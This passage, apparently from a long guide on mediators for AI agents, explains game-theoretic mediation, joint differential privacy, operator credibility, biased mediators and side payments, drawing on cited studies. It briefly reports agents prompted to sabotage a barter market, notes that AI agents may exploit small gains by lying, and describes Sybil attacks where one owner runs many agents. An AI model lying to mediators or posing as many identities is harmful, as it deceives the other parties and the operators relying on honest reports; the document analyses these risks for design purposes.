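Mediation did worst in the only game with three players. Part of the problem was the mediators that agents proposed. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, delegating was an equilibrium under 80–89% of the proposals, but that share was about 22% lower in the other two games. Some agents also failed to use a good mediator. GPT-4o achieved only 24% of the possible gain under mediation, compared with 85–87% for the best three agents. It sometimes concluded that delegating was its best choice but randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable".

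Mediation worked better once weak agents became rare. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which higher-earning models gradually replaced the others, payoffs under mediation rose to 100%.

Agents may also choose mediation for some dealings and not others. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) had 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents barter goods for 200 rounds and gradually added programs that always cheated. Agents could choose whether to use a free mediator for each trade, and they used it for 57.8% of trades. Honest agents earned an average of 1,556 over the whole run, compared with 1,209 when they could only talk to each other.

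Contracts did worse than talk alone in this market, at 1,130. Agents had to take several steps to agree to a contract and faced a penalty for breaking it, and they rejected or ignored about 30% of contracts. This suggests that a mediator should be easy to join. However, the researchers ran each condition only once. When they replaced the simple cheats with agents prompted to sabotage the market, honest agents' earnings under mediation at first rose to 1,773. Ng and Shen attribute the increase to the extra trading partners, but it may also mean that results vary a lot between runs.

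A high acceptance rate does not prove that everyone benefits. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents crossed a board by using up coloured chips. Before moving, they could negotiate a contract, which a separate model interpreted. Agents accepted contracts 86% of the time on average, but Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted only 67%.

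On some boards, one player could finish alone and the other needed help, much as A can do well at the loading bay without a mediator. Contracts that specified which squares each player would pay for raised the weaker player's score by 68% but made no significant difference to the stronger player's. The stronger player could do better with contracts that transferred points instead. When it made a take-it-or-leave-it offer, its average net gain was 7.4 points, compared with the 20 points a player earned for reaching the goal.

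### Charging for the service

If a mediator charges a fee, an agent's gain from joining must at least cover it. Firms that average 4.67 in the random equilibrium would pay up to about 0.58 each per morning to an advising mediator whose rule gives them 5.25, and up to 1.33 to an acting mediator that gives them 6.

The circumstances in which the operator charges a fee matter as much as the fee's size. If the mediator in the prisoner's dilemma charges every joiner a fee *f*, joining is no longer weakly dominant, because an agent that joins alone pays the fee and gets nothing in return. If A expects B to defect whenever B stays out, A will join only if it thinks the probability that B will join is at least *f*/2. But if the mediator charges only when both agents join, joining remains weakly dominant for any fee below 2.

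Ng and Shen also tested a court that charged agents 1 to file a complaint, fined them 2 more if the complaint failed, and awarded the victim 3 if it succeeded. Agents rarely used the court, and honest agents earned 852, well below the 1,209 they earned without a court.

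## Getting honest reports when many agents use one mediator

With thousands of agents, the linear program for honest reporting becomes too large to solve, and the designer is unlikely to know how probable each type is. But large numbers also help, because one agent among thousands has little effect on the others. Kearns and colleagues used this to make honesty nearly optimal without payments, penalties or any knowledge of how types are distributed.

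### How one report can switch the outcome

An agent with little effect on other agents' payoffs may still have a large effect on the mediator's calculation. *Mechanism Design in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2012), an earlier version of the same work, gives an example in which many people choose between the beach and the mountains. If a fraction *p* of them go to the beach, a beach type gets 10*p* there and 5(1 − *p*) in the mountains. A mountain type gets 5*p* at the beach and 10(1 − *p*) in the mountains. Everyone likes company, so everyone going to the beach is an equilibrium, and so is everyone going to the mountains.

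Suppose the mediator sends everyone to the beach if fewer than half of the reports come from beach types, and to the mountains otherwise. With 51 mountain types and 50 beach types, everyone goes to the beach and each mountain type gets 5. If one mountain type claims to be a beach type, everyone goes to the mountains and the liar gets 10. A mountain type can also change the choice to the mountains by staying out, because the mediator then counts 50 beach types out of 100, which is exactly half.

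One person's choice of destination changes anyone else's payoff by only about 0.1, but one person's report changes it by 5. This rule sends the majority where they would rather not go, but more sensible rules can have the same weakness. A small change in a linear program can change its solution a lot, so a mediator that always picks the best equilibrium may switch to a very different one because of a single report.

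### Large games and joint differential privacy

A game is *λ-large* if one agent's change of action can change any other agent's payoff by at most λ. An agent's action may affect its own payoff by any amount. If 10,000 trucks share a set of bays and payoffs run from 0 to 1, λ might be about 1/10,000. The two-truck loading bay game is not large, because when B goes, A can cut B's payoff from 7 to 0, the full range of payoffs in the game, by switching from Wait to Go.

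In a large game, the mediator still needs a way to compute an equilibrium that hardly depends on any one report. *Differential privacy* measures this kind of dependence. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced it in 2006 to limit the harm people could suffer from letting others use their data. A mediator *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every agent *i*, every two reports *t*<sub>i</sub> and *s*<sub>i</sub> it could make, all possible reports *t*<sub>−i</sub> from the others, and every set *S* of possible outputs,

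$$\Pr[M(t_i,t_{-i})\in S]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(s_i,t_{-i})\in S]+\delta$$

If ε is 0.05, then *e*<sup>ε</sup> is about 1.05, so changing one report can make an outcome at most about 5% more likely, apart from the small allowance δ.

Ordinary differential privacy is too strict for a mediator, because the mediator's output includes the recommendation it gives each agent, which must depend on that agent's report. A driver who reports that she is going to the airport needs a route to the airport, but with ε = 0.05 she would be almost as likely to get that route if she had reported the harbour.

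*Joint differential privacy* applies the same inequality only to what the other agents hear. Writing *M*<sub>−i</sub> for the recommendations to everyone except agent *i*, it requires

$$\Pr[M_{-i}(t_i,t_{-i})\in S]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M_{-i}(s_i,t_{-i})\in S]+\delta$$

The driver's own route can now depend on her destination as much as it needs to, while everyone else's routes barely respond to it.

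The condition also protects secrets. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a firm's load is urgent, then sees the recommendations to every agent except the firm. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0, the rival's estimate can rise to at most about 51%. The operator still sees every report. If a language model adds an explanation to each recommendation, the condition must cover that text too.

### Why privacy makes honesty nearly optimal

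Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and *U*, and the mediator is (ε, δ)-jointly private. Suppose also that, with probability at least 1 − β, it recommends an η-approximate Nash equilibrium of the game that the reports describe. This means that no agent could gain more than η by changing only its own action. Kearns and colleagues prove that if everyone else reports honestly and obeys, an agent that does anything else can gain at most

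$$\eta + U(\varepsilon + \beta + \delta)$$

The proof compares an honest agent with one that lies and then uses its recommendation however it likes:

1. When the mediator finds an equilibrium, an honest and obedient agent gets within η of the best response to what the others do.
2. If the agent lies, the distribution of the others' actions barely changes. The average payoff from best-responding to those actions can therefore rise by at most *U*(ε + δ).
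3. No way of using a recommendation can beat a best response to the others' actual actions, so lying and then disobeying gains at most η + *U*(ε + δ).
4. With probability at most β, the mediator fails to find an equilibrium. This can cost the honest agent up to *U*, which adds *U*β to the bound.

For example, if *U* = 1, η = 0.02, ε = 0.05 and β = δ = 0.001, the most an agent can gain is 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.072, or about 7% of the largest possible payoff. Most of this comes from ε. A designer could reduce ε by adding noise, but the noise would make the equilibrium less exact and so increase η.

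The bound covers the double deviation that broke the rule for rushed and calm trucks. It also covers staying out, because the definition of joint privacy counts a missing report as another possible report. The bound holds for every combination of types, so neither the agents nor the designer need to guess which types are likely.

Kearns and colleagues also show that some gain from lying is unavoidable. In one example, the first person strongly prefers either the beach or the mountains and would slightly rather be alone. The second person has only a slight preference for being with the first. In the only exact equilibrium, both go to the first person's favourite place. But the first person can do a little better by naming the other place, because the second person is then sent there and the first can be alone at the favourite.

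A designer should not assume that AI agents will overlook a gain of 0.072. A person might not bother to work out how to get such a small gain, but an agent that can run a published rule thousands of times with different reports might easily find a way.

### Computing recommendations privately

Kearns and colleagues give two algorithms. One is for *congestion games*, in which agents choose among shared facilities, such as roads or loading bays, and the cost of each facility depends on how many agents use it. The mediator simulates the agents' choices internally:

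1. It gives each agent a starting action and keeps a noisy count of the agents at each facility.
2. It goes through the agents in turn. If the noisy counts suggest that an agent could cut its cost by at least some threshold, the mediator moves it to its best option and updates the counts.
3. When no agent has a worthwhile move left, the mediator recommends to each agent the action it ended with.

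Each agent's final action depends only on its own type, its starting action and the history of the noisy counts. So if the counts are differentially private, the recommendations are jointly private, and the mediator could even publish the counts.

The noise can be small because no agent moves very often. After an agent has moved to its best option, many others must move before it has reason to move again. With two bays and a threshold of 0.2, each truck provably moves at most 400 times, however many trucks there are, as long as the counts stay accurate. The counters also limit the noise by storing noisy subtotals for blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more steps instead of adding new noise at every step. The count after 13 steps is the sum of three subtotals, for the first eight steps, the next four and the last one. After a million steps, a count needs at most 20 subtotals.

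The other algorithm works for any large game and uses *no-regret learning*, a family of methods for improving a strategy by trial and error. Each simulated agent starts by choosing among its actions at random. In each round, the mediator computes how well each action would do against the other agents' current strategies, adds noise to the results, and shifts each agent's strategy towards the actions that seem to do better. After many rounds, no agent could have gained much by consistently replacing one of its actions with another. The mediator then picks one round at random for all agents and draws each agent's recommendation from its strategy in that round. The result is an approximate correlated equilibrium.

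An agent's type affects the others only through its simulated strategy, which in a large game changes their results by at most λ. The noise needs to hide only this small change. More rounds bring the strategies closer to equilibrium but also give information more chances to leak, so each round needs more noise.

A language model can translate messages into forms for either algorithm, but the privacy proof then holds only if the model processes each message in a separate call. If one call processed all the messages, a single message could change everyone's forms, and the noise added in the later steps would no longer guarantee privacy.

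### Why a weak mediator needs more than a correlated equilibrium

The no-regret algorithm gives a strong mediator, meaning one that can verify agents' types. Kearns and colleagues suggest that verification is realistic where the law punishes misstatements, as in financial markets, or where the mediator can test a claim, as with blood types in organ matching. A weak mediator cannot verify types and needs a Nash equilibrium, which the congestion algorithm provides.

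Another beach-and-mountain example shows why. Player 1 doesn't care where anyone goes. Player 2 gets 1/2 for choosing the beach, plus 1 for being with Player 1 if Player 2 is social, or for being apart from Player 1 if Player 2 is antisocial. The mediator sends Player 1 to either place with equal probability. If Player 2 reports being social, the mediator recommends the beach. If Player 2 reports being antisocial, the mediator recommends the place where Player 1 isn't going.

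| What a social Player 2 does | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Reports social and obeys | 1 |
| Reports social and goes to the mountains | 1/2 |
| Reports antisocial and obeys | 1/4 |
| Reports antisocial and does the opposite | 5/4 |

This mediator is perfectly jointly private, because Player 2's report has no effect on what Player 1 hears. For each report, it recommends an exact correlated equilibrium. Player 2 can still gain by lying, because a false report gets it a recommendation that reveals where Player 1 is going. Joint privacy limits what others can learn from an agent's report, but not what the agent itself can learn by making that report. Adding players doesn't help, since Player 2 could want to match the majority of a large crowd.

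In a Nash equilibrium, an agent learns nothing from its recommendation about the other agents' random draws. The congestion algorithm recommends a definite action to each agent, and each action is nearly a best response to all the others, so an agent would gain little even if it saw everyone else's recommendation. The loading-bay mediator lacks this protection because its whole advantage over the random equilibrium depends on keeping recommendations secret.

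### How many agents the guarantee needs

For large games with *n* agents, *k* actions each and λ of about 1/*n*, Kearns and colleagues bound the gain from deviating by a quantity that grows in proportion to

$$\frac{\sqrt{k\log n}}{n^{1/4}}$$

They also prove that, for a fixed level of privacy, no private method that works for all large two-action games can have an equilibrium error η much below 1/√(*n* log *n*). The table gives both expressions for two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, leaving out constants and hidden logarithms.

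| Agents | Bound on the gain from deviating | Lower limit on η for private methods |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.047 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.0033 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.17 | 0.00027 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.06 | 0.00002 |

With 100 agents, the bound rules out almost nothing, since no agent could gain more than 1 anyway. Even with 10,000, it allows a liar to gain 43% of the largest possible payoff. Reducing that to 1% would take about 280 billion agents.

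Restoring the constants makes this much worse. With two actions and the values from the 0.072 example, the sufficient conditions in the proof for the no-regret algorithm hold only with at least about 600 trillion agents. A tighter proof would lower that number, and a real mediator may do far better than its worst-case guarantee. But an operator with 10,000 agents can't rely on the theorem alone. The operator should also simulate the mediator on realistic reports, change one report at a time, and measure the most an agent can gain by lying.

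The lower limit comes from using a mediator to answer questions about a secret database. In the game that Kearns and colleagues construct, some agents each hold a secret bit and do best to play it. Other agents do best to play the binary digits of the answer to a question such as "What fraction of this group holds a 1?" A mediator that computed a very accurate equilibrium would therefore answer all the questions accurately. Dinur and Nissim, and later Dwork and Yekhanin, had already shown that enough accurate answers compromise a database's privacy. A mediator with a much smaller error would have to get honest reports by some means other than privacy, or be designed for a narrower class of games.

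Repeated use weakens the guarantee as well. If a firm could gain 0.072 each morning by lying, it could gain 18 over 250 mornings. *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (2026) studies agents that lie while solving a problem together over many rounds. It compares methods partly on whether the total gain from persistent lying stays bounded, and notes that methods based on joint privacy give up accuracy to achieve truthfulness.

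Secrets that don't change from day to day leak gradually. Under the standard formula for combining private calculations, 250 mornings at ε = 0.05 give a total ε of about 3.6. A rival who began the year 50% sure of a suspicion about a firm's long-run costs could end it about 97% sure. To keep the yearly total near 0.05, the mediator would need an ε of about 0.00085 each morning, which requires far more noise.

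### Which equilibrium the agents get

Kearns and colleagues give algorithms that find an equilibrium, but it may not be a good one. They cite a proof by Barman and Ligett that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can find an approximate correlated equilibrium of every game and also guarantee any worthwhile total payoff. The linear program for the loading bay avoids this problem only because the game is tiny. The problem is also less serious in what Roughgarden calls *smooth games*, which include standard models of road traffic, because every approximate correlated equilibrium of these games achieves a substantial fraction of the best possible total.

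Cummings, Kearns and colleagues (2015), in *Privacy and Truthful Equilibrium Selection for Aggregative Games*, built a weak mediator for large *aggregative games*, in which an agent's payoff depends on its own action and a few totals, such as the combined weight of the trucks at each bay. The designer can choose any objective that adds up a score for each agent's action, and the mediator will come close to the best equilibrium for that objective. With *d* totals, an agent gains at most about √*d*/*n*<sup>1/3</sup> by deviating, again leaving out constants and logarithms. Halving this bound takes eight times as many agents, compared with 16 times for a bound that shrinks as *n*<sup>1/4</sup>.

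The mediator guesses the totals and works out which actions would be nearly optimal for each agent if the guess were right. A linear program then checks whether the agents could produce those totals using only such actions. The mediator does this for a grid of guesses and privately selects one that passes the check and has the best score. The grid grows very quickly with the number of totals. With 20 possible values for each total, three bays require 8,000 guesses and ten require about 10 trillion.

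Cummings and colleagues apply this to a market in which an operator recommends trades and sets prices. The price of each contract rises from 0 to 1 as the number of buyers minus the number of sellers moves across a range of width *w*. A wider range makes prices less sensitive to any one trader, so a trader gains less by lying, but the operator can lose up to *w*/16 on each contract. With a million traders and *w* = 4,000, the loss is at most 250 per contract. An operator that controls prices can therefore make a game larger, in the theorem's sense, by accepting this possible loss.

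### What remains open

| Large games covered | Kind of mediator | Type of equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| All | Strong | Correlated |
| Congestion games | Weak | Nash |
| Aggregative games | Weak | Nash, with a choice of objective |

Kearns and colleagues left open whether weak mediators exist for all large games, and the question still appears to be unsolved. *Differentially Private Equilibrium Finding in Polymatrix Games* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2025) cites only papers from 2014 and 2015 for methods that rely on a trusted central server.

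There is at least a computational obstacle. Large games have approximate equilibria in which every agent plays a definite action, but *PPAD-Complete Pure Approximate Nash Equilibria in Lipschitz Games* (2022) shows that finding one is PPAD-complete, so no fast algorithm for it is known. A slow weak mediator might still exist, or a fast one that gets honest reports in some other way.

Later work has extended the method. *Optimal, Truthful, and Private Securities Lending* (2019) uses noisy counts of bids to set prices in an auction. If the auction is large enough, bidding honestly is close to optimal for almost every bidder, whatever the others do. *Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2024) extends joint privacy to agents that learn over many steps in a changing environment. This setting is closer to how a mediator would work if it learned its rule from experience.

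Liu and colleagues study how agents can find an equilibrium by exchanging messages when they have no trusted mediator. They prove that if an eavesdropper can see every channel, no method can make both the error and the loss of privacy arbitrarily small, however many agents there are. If the eavesdropper sees only a limited number of channels, their algorithm makes both shrink as the number of agents grows. The algorithm applies to games made up of pairwise interactions, and it finds only a *coarse* correlated equilibrium, in which no fixed action does better on average than always obeying. Agents in such an equilibrium can still have good reason to disobey, as the players do in the rock-paper-scissors example.

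### Few agents, or many with one owner

Joint privacy doesn't help much when only two firms share a loading bay. If firm A's load is urgent, the mediator needs to tell firm B to wait, but with ε = 0.05, A's report can make that instruction only about 5% more likely. The mediator would have to almost ignore both reports. In small games, it's better to check the honesty constraints directly, verify the reports or use an acting mediator.

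A mediator can have this problem even with thousands of users. If 10,000 firms use it in 5,000 separate pairs, each firm's payoff depends heavily on one other firm, so the game is not large. A single firm that sends a tenth of all the trucks would also have too much influence.

An owner with many agents can break the guarantee in two ways. First, the effects of changing several reports multiply. With ten agents, the privacy inequality applies ten times, so at ε = 0.05 the factor grows from 1.05 to *e*<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 1.65. With 100 agents it grows to about 148, which gives no protection. Second, a Nash equilibrium rules out gains only for agents that deviate alone. An owner could profit by having ten trucks disobey together even if none of them would gain by disobeying separately.

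A mediator therefore needs to count owners as well as agents. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025) distinguishes *principals*, the real economic actors, from the *identities* that submit reports. It treats a principal as small only if its share of all identities shrinks towards zero as the market grows.

Software agents can easily create extra identities. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes *Sybil attacks*, in which one agent poses as many to sway any process that depends on the number of agents. Its example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 agents each. For 1.5 million independent agents with two actions, the bound on the gain from deviating is about 0.15. If each owner counts as one agent, the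 bound rises to 0.39, and even that is too low, because an owner that controls 88 agents has far more than two actions.

Agents with different owners may also behave alike if they run on the same model. The theorem assumes that everyone else is honest, so it doesn't cover cases where a model update leads a third of the agents to start lying in the same way.

The operator can reduce the problem of one owner running many agents by verifying who owns each agent, capping the number per owner, and adding enough noise to cover the largest permitted fleet. If the cap is 20 agents and the operator wants an ε of 0.05 for a whole fleet, it must set ε to 0.0025 for each agent. This limits how much a fleet's reports can change everyone else's recommendations, but it doesn't stop the fleet's agents from jointly disobeying their own.

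## Checking what the operator gains by bending the rule

A mediator's operator has its own interests. It may charge fees, own one of the firms it advises, or hope to sell one of them something else. Before trusting a mediator, an agent should ask what the operator could gain by departing from the announced rule, and who would notice if it did.

### Obedience is no evidence of neutrality

Suppose the operator of the loading-bay mediator announces the best even-handed rule but secretly uses another.

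| | Announced rule | Secret rule |
|---|---|---|
| (Wait, Wait) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| (Go, Wait) | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| (Wait, Go) | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| A's average payoff | 5.25 | 5.7 |
| B's average payoff | 5.25 | 4.2 |

Both firms would obey the secret rule even if they knew about it. When B hears Wait, A goes five times in eight, so B averages 3.5 by waiting and about 2.6 by going. When A hears Wait, it averages 4.4 by waiting and 4.2 by going. But the obedience test only compares following a recommendation with ignoring it. It doesn't detect that B's overall average of 4.2 is less than B was promised, or less than the 4.67 B would average in the random equilibrium with no mediator.

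B's own recommendations are weak evidence that the operator has bent the rule. B hears Wait on 80% of mornings instead of 75%, and that gap takes about 675 mornings to reach three standard errors. If B can also see A's truck, it will see A go on half of all mornings instead of a quarter, a gap that reaches three standard errors in only about 27 mornings. But if the operator instead replaces (Wait, Wait) with (Go, Wait) on only one morning in a hundred, even a B with a clear view of the bay would need nearly 17,000 mornings.

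### Deviations with an innocent explanation

Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, give a precise account of what an operator can get away with. They model an auctioneer who communicates privately with each bidder, but note that the same analysis applies to anyone who runs a mechanism, such as a school admissions authority. A deviation from the announced rule is *safe* if everything each agent sees has an innocent explanation. Let *o*<sub>i</sub> be what agent *i* sees, including its own messages and its own result. A deviation is safe if, for every agent *i* and all types *t*, there are some types *s*<sub>−i</sub> that the others might have had for which

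$$o_i(\text{deviation},\,t_i,\,t_{-i}) = o_i(\text{announced rule},\,t_i,\,s_{-i})$$

A rule is *credible* if the operator prefers following it to any safe deviation.

One of their examples is a middleman who carries a seller's price to a buyer and takes a 10% commission. If the seller asks for 100, the middleman can quote 120 and keep the extra 20 when the buyer accepts. The buyer assumes the seller asked for 120, and the seller receives what it expected. An AI agent that relays offers between two others could do the same.

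Random rules give the operator even more room to cheat undetected. Akbarpour and Li count an observation as innocent if any honest draw could have produced it. Under the announced rule, B may hear Wait and watch A drive in on any single morning at the loading bay, so the operator can safely pick whichever of the three pairs it likes. Akbarpour and Li show that a random rule is credible only if the operator doesn't care which draw comes up. If the rule is a prompt to a language model, nobody knows which outputs it excludes, so almost any recommendation has an innocent explanation.

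Two agents that compare their records can rule out explanations that neither could rule out alone. At the loading bay, though, A benefits from the secret rule and has no reason to show B its record. The operator could instead publish each morning's draw after the trucks have left. This wouldn't affect obedience, since the morning is over and the next draw is independent. B could then check the frequencies, but not whether the operator chose a particular draw by hand.

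An operator can also cheat by changing which agents it contacts and in what order. In one of Akbarpour and Li's examples, the auctioneer gets its favourite outcome only by questioning the third agent before the second. If a mediator asks follow-up questions, its rule should specify which agents it will question and when.

### The auction trilemma

In a second-price auction, each bidder does best to bid its true value, but the operator can easily cheat. Suppose the two highest sealed bids are $100 and $60. The winner should pay $60, but the operator can claim that someone bid $99 and charge that instead. Akbarpour and Li quote a Connecticut auctioneer whose wife was upset that he had charged a trusting customer his full bid on every lot. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023) connects this kind of manipulation to the US government's 2023 antitrust case over Google's advertising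 auctions.

A first-price auction removes the opportunity, because the winner pays its own bid and an invented rival bid doesn't raise that price. But bidders must then guess how far below their values to bid.

In an ascending auction, the price rises until one bidder remains. The operator can still invent a rival, but it doesn't know how high the remaining bidder will go. Suppose each bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, and the second-to-last bidder drops out at $60. The operator can sell for $60 now. If it pretends that someone else is still bidding and pushes the price to $70, the remaining bidder will stay in with probability 3/4, so the expected revenue falls to $52.50.

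| Auction | One sealed bid each | Honest bidding is always best | Operator has no reason to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

Akbarpour and Li prove that no revenue-maximising auction can have all three properties, assuming that bidders draw their values independently from the same well-behaved distribution and that only winners pay. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that if the seller has private information about its costs, even the best first-price auction is no longer credible, though an ascending auction can be credible.

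The trilemma is a problem for the mediators in earlier sections, which collect every agent's type in a single round of truthful reports. Under the revelation principle, this loses nothing when the operator is honest. But it also gives a dishonest operator all the information it needs to work out how far it can push each agent. A mediator that asks only whether an hour's delay would cost more than 10, then whether it would cost more than 20, learns less and so has less to exploit.

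Another solution is to use cryptographic commitments, which stop the operator from inventing bids after it has seen the real ones. Auctions that use them can maximise revenue, reward honest bidding and be credible in two rounds, if the distribution of bidders' values meets a further condition. According to *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026), researchers have extended this result to sales with certain limits on who can win together, known as matroid constraints, and shown that it fails beyond them.

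### Can a biased mediator be more believable?

The operator may also care about the outcome itself. In *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003), a mediator tells one side in a dispute whether the other is willing to fight. Kydd argues that a neutral mediator who only wants peace will not be believable.

For example, suppose a buyer values a service at 120 and thinks the seller is equally likely to accept 50 or to insist on 90. Offering 90 would gain the buyer 30 for certain, while offering 50 would gain 70 half the time, or 35 on average. The buyer therefore offers 50, and half of all negotiations fail. Suppose a mediator has an estimate of the seller's limit that is right 75% of the time. If the buyer could rely on that estimate, its average gain would rise to 41.25 and only one negotiation in eight would fail.

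But a mediator whose only goal is a deal will always tell the buyer that the seller is tough, because an offer of 90 never fails. The buyer knows this and ignores the mediator, so half the talks still fail. A mediator with a share in the buyer's profits has a reason to be honest. If it thinks the seller is flexible, telling the truth earns the buyer an average of 52.5, while exaggerating the seller's toughness earns the buyer 30. With a 10% share, the mediator will tell the truth unless a failed negotiation costs it more than 9.

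A mediator can favour neither side and still have a reason to lie. A platform that earns a fixed fee for each completed deal is in this position. Kydd also finds that bias is useful only up to a point, because a mediator that is too partisan will advise the side it favours against concessions that side would want to make.

Kydd illustrates the argument with two wars. In 1982, the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, warned Argentina that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but Haig sympathized with Britain, and Argentina's leader did not believe him. In 1999, Serbia believed a Russian envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, about the threat of a NATO ground invasion, and Kydd attributes this to Russia's sympathy for Serbia. Two cases can't establish the theory, and there are other explanations for Serbia's decision to concede.

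Later models reach different conclusions, partly because they define bias differently. *Biased Mediators in Conflict Resolution* (Salamanca, 2023) explains that Rauchhaus's 2006 model is very similar to Kydd's but finds that impartial mediators do better. Rauchhaus calls a mediator biased only if its ideal outcome lies outside the range between the two parties' ideals. The results also depend on the mediator's task. Kydd's 2006 follow-up, *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, covers mediators who try to persuade two sides to trust each other. In that model, one-sided mediators fail, and so do those that care only about cooperation. To succeed in a single meeting, a mediator must care about the issue and have moderate views. A wish to keep a reputation for honesty can make up for a limited amount of bias.

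### Where the mediator gets its information

Kydd assumes that the mediator already knows something about the other side. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, study a mediator that has to rely on what the parties tell it. They prove that when the parties are uncertain about each other's costs or resolve, and either can refuse a settlement, such a mediator can achieve only what the parties could achieve by talking directly, whatever its bias. For example, a seller that would accept 50 will tell a credible mediator that it needs 90, for the same reason that it would tell the buyer so.

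They also reanalysed data on 688 disputes between states. Mediators that only passed on information, and had no independent source of it, had no significant effect on whether disputes ended.

Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) are more hopeful. In their model, a mediator that keeps reports confidential and gives advice can prevent conflict as effectively as an arbitrator that can enforce a settlement. One difference is that their parties may be hiding military strength, which affects both sides' payoffs from war, whereas a party's resolve affects only its own payoff. An operator should therefore find out what its agents are hiding before assuming that private reports will help. Independent evidence, such as the cargo manifest at the loading bay, makes the mediator useful in either case.

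### Commitment can matter more than bias

Kydd's mediator cares how the dispute ends and can say whatever suits it at the time. Salamanca instead models a mediator that has no stake in the outcome and commits to a rule both parties know, and gets different results. In this model, a mediator is biased if it commits to the rule that most benefits one party.

Suppose a buyer must decide how long to inspect a delivery. The goods are equally likely to be sound or doubtful, and only the supplier knows which. If they are sound, the buyer wants to inspect them for 2 hours and the supplier wants 0. If they are doubtful, the buyer wants 12 hours and the supplier wants 6. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the actual hours and the hours it prefers.

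If the supplier speaks to the buyer directly, it will always say that the goods are sound, because even for doubtful goods it prefers 2 hours to 12. The buyer therefore ignores it and inspects for 7 hours, with an average loss of 25. Salamanca's formulas give a better rule:

1. If the supplier reports doubtful goods, the mediator recommends 10 hours.
2. If the supplier reports sound goods, the mediator recommends 2 hours with probability 3/4 and 10 hours otherwise.

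A supplier with doubtful goods no longer gains by lying, because 2 hours and 10 hours are equally far from the 6 it wants. A buyer that hears 10 knows the goods have an 80% chance of being doubtful, which makes 10 hours its best choice. The buyer's average loss falls to 10, and the supplier's from 25 to 22. A mediator committed to either side's interests would choose this rule.

The mediator's bias matters when the buyer's and supplier's interests conflict more sharply. If the supplier wants 3 hours for sound goods instead of 0, a mediator that favors the supplier will pass on nothing, and the buyer's loss returns to 25. A mediator that favors the buyer would still follow the rule, keeping the buyer's loss at 10.

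The rule works only because the mediator sometimes recommends 10 hours for goods it knows are sound. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) find more generally that a neutral mediator should both filter what it hears and add noise to it, and that mediation beats direct negotiation unless the conflict is mild. But a mediator that aims to help the buyer and can make a new choice each time will stop adding noise. The buyer will then respond to a recommendation of 10 hours by inspecting for 12, and suppliers will go back to lying.

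If a mediator can't commit to a rule, a designer might instead pick one with the right interests. *Communication via a strategic mediator* (Ivanov, 2010) proves that for any difference in interests between an expert and the person it advises, some self-interested mediator would serve that person as well as the best committed mediator. This is hard to use in practice because the designer has to know everyone's interests, including the mediator's.

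### Side payments

An operator with no stake in the outcome can acquire one by taking payment from an agent. Each time the loading-bay operator replaces (Wait, Wait) with (Go, Wait), A gains 1 and B loses 4. A would pay up to 1 for the change, and an operator that earns the same fee whatever happens would accept any positive amount. B would pay up to 4 to prevent it, but B doesn't know about the deal.

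*Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* calls a rule *strongly credible* if it is credible and no such deal could benefit both the operator and one bidder without the other bidders being able to detect it. The loading-bay rule fails this test even with a flat fee, because although the fee removes the operator's reason to cheat alone, an agent still has a reason to pay the operator to cheat.

Jean Tirole analysed this problem in 1986 for an employer that relies on a supervisor to report on a worker. The worker may bribe the supervisor to hide unfavourable evidence, so the employer has to make an honest report worth at least as much to the supervisor as the bribe. The loading-bay firms could similarly require a deposit that the operator loses if an auditor finds an altered draw. If the auditor checks one morning in a hundred at random and always recognises an altered draw, the deposit must be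 at least 100 to match a bribe of 1. If the auditor catches only half of the altered draws it checks, the deposit must be at least 200.

Instead of making a side payment in cash, A could buy other services from the operator at a generous price or promise it a larger contract next year. An auditor therefore needs to see all the business between the operator and the agents, including anything that passes through their parent companies.

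### Who pays, and for what

The simplest check is to calculate what the operator earns from each possible recommendation. The table shows these earnings for four ways of charging the loading-bay firms.

| Fee | (Wait, Wait) | (Go, Wait) | (Wait, Go) | What the operator prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 from each firm every morning | 1 | 1 | 1 | No preference |
| 10% of both firms' payoffs | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | (Wait, Wait) |
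| 10% of A's payoff | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | (Go, Wait) |
| 0.5 from a firm that goes first | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Either one-sided pair |

A share of both payoffs, which looks like the fairest incentive, tempts the operator to recommend (Wait, Wait) too often, and firms that find out will stop following its recommendations. A charge for going first leads the operator to avoid (Wait, Wait) altogether. If it alternates between the other two pairs, each firm averages 4.5 before fees, less than in the random equilibrium. Only the flat fee gives the operator no reason to prefer one draw to another.

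An outcome-based fee doesn't always disqualify a mediator. Yamaguchi (2025), in *Bilateral Bargaining with a Biased Intermediary*, studies an intermediary that proposes a price, takes a percentage of it, and can't commit to a rule. Like an estate agent, it prefers high prices and so shares the seller's interests. Yamaguchi compares this intermediary with a seller that makes its own offer.

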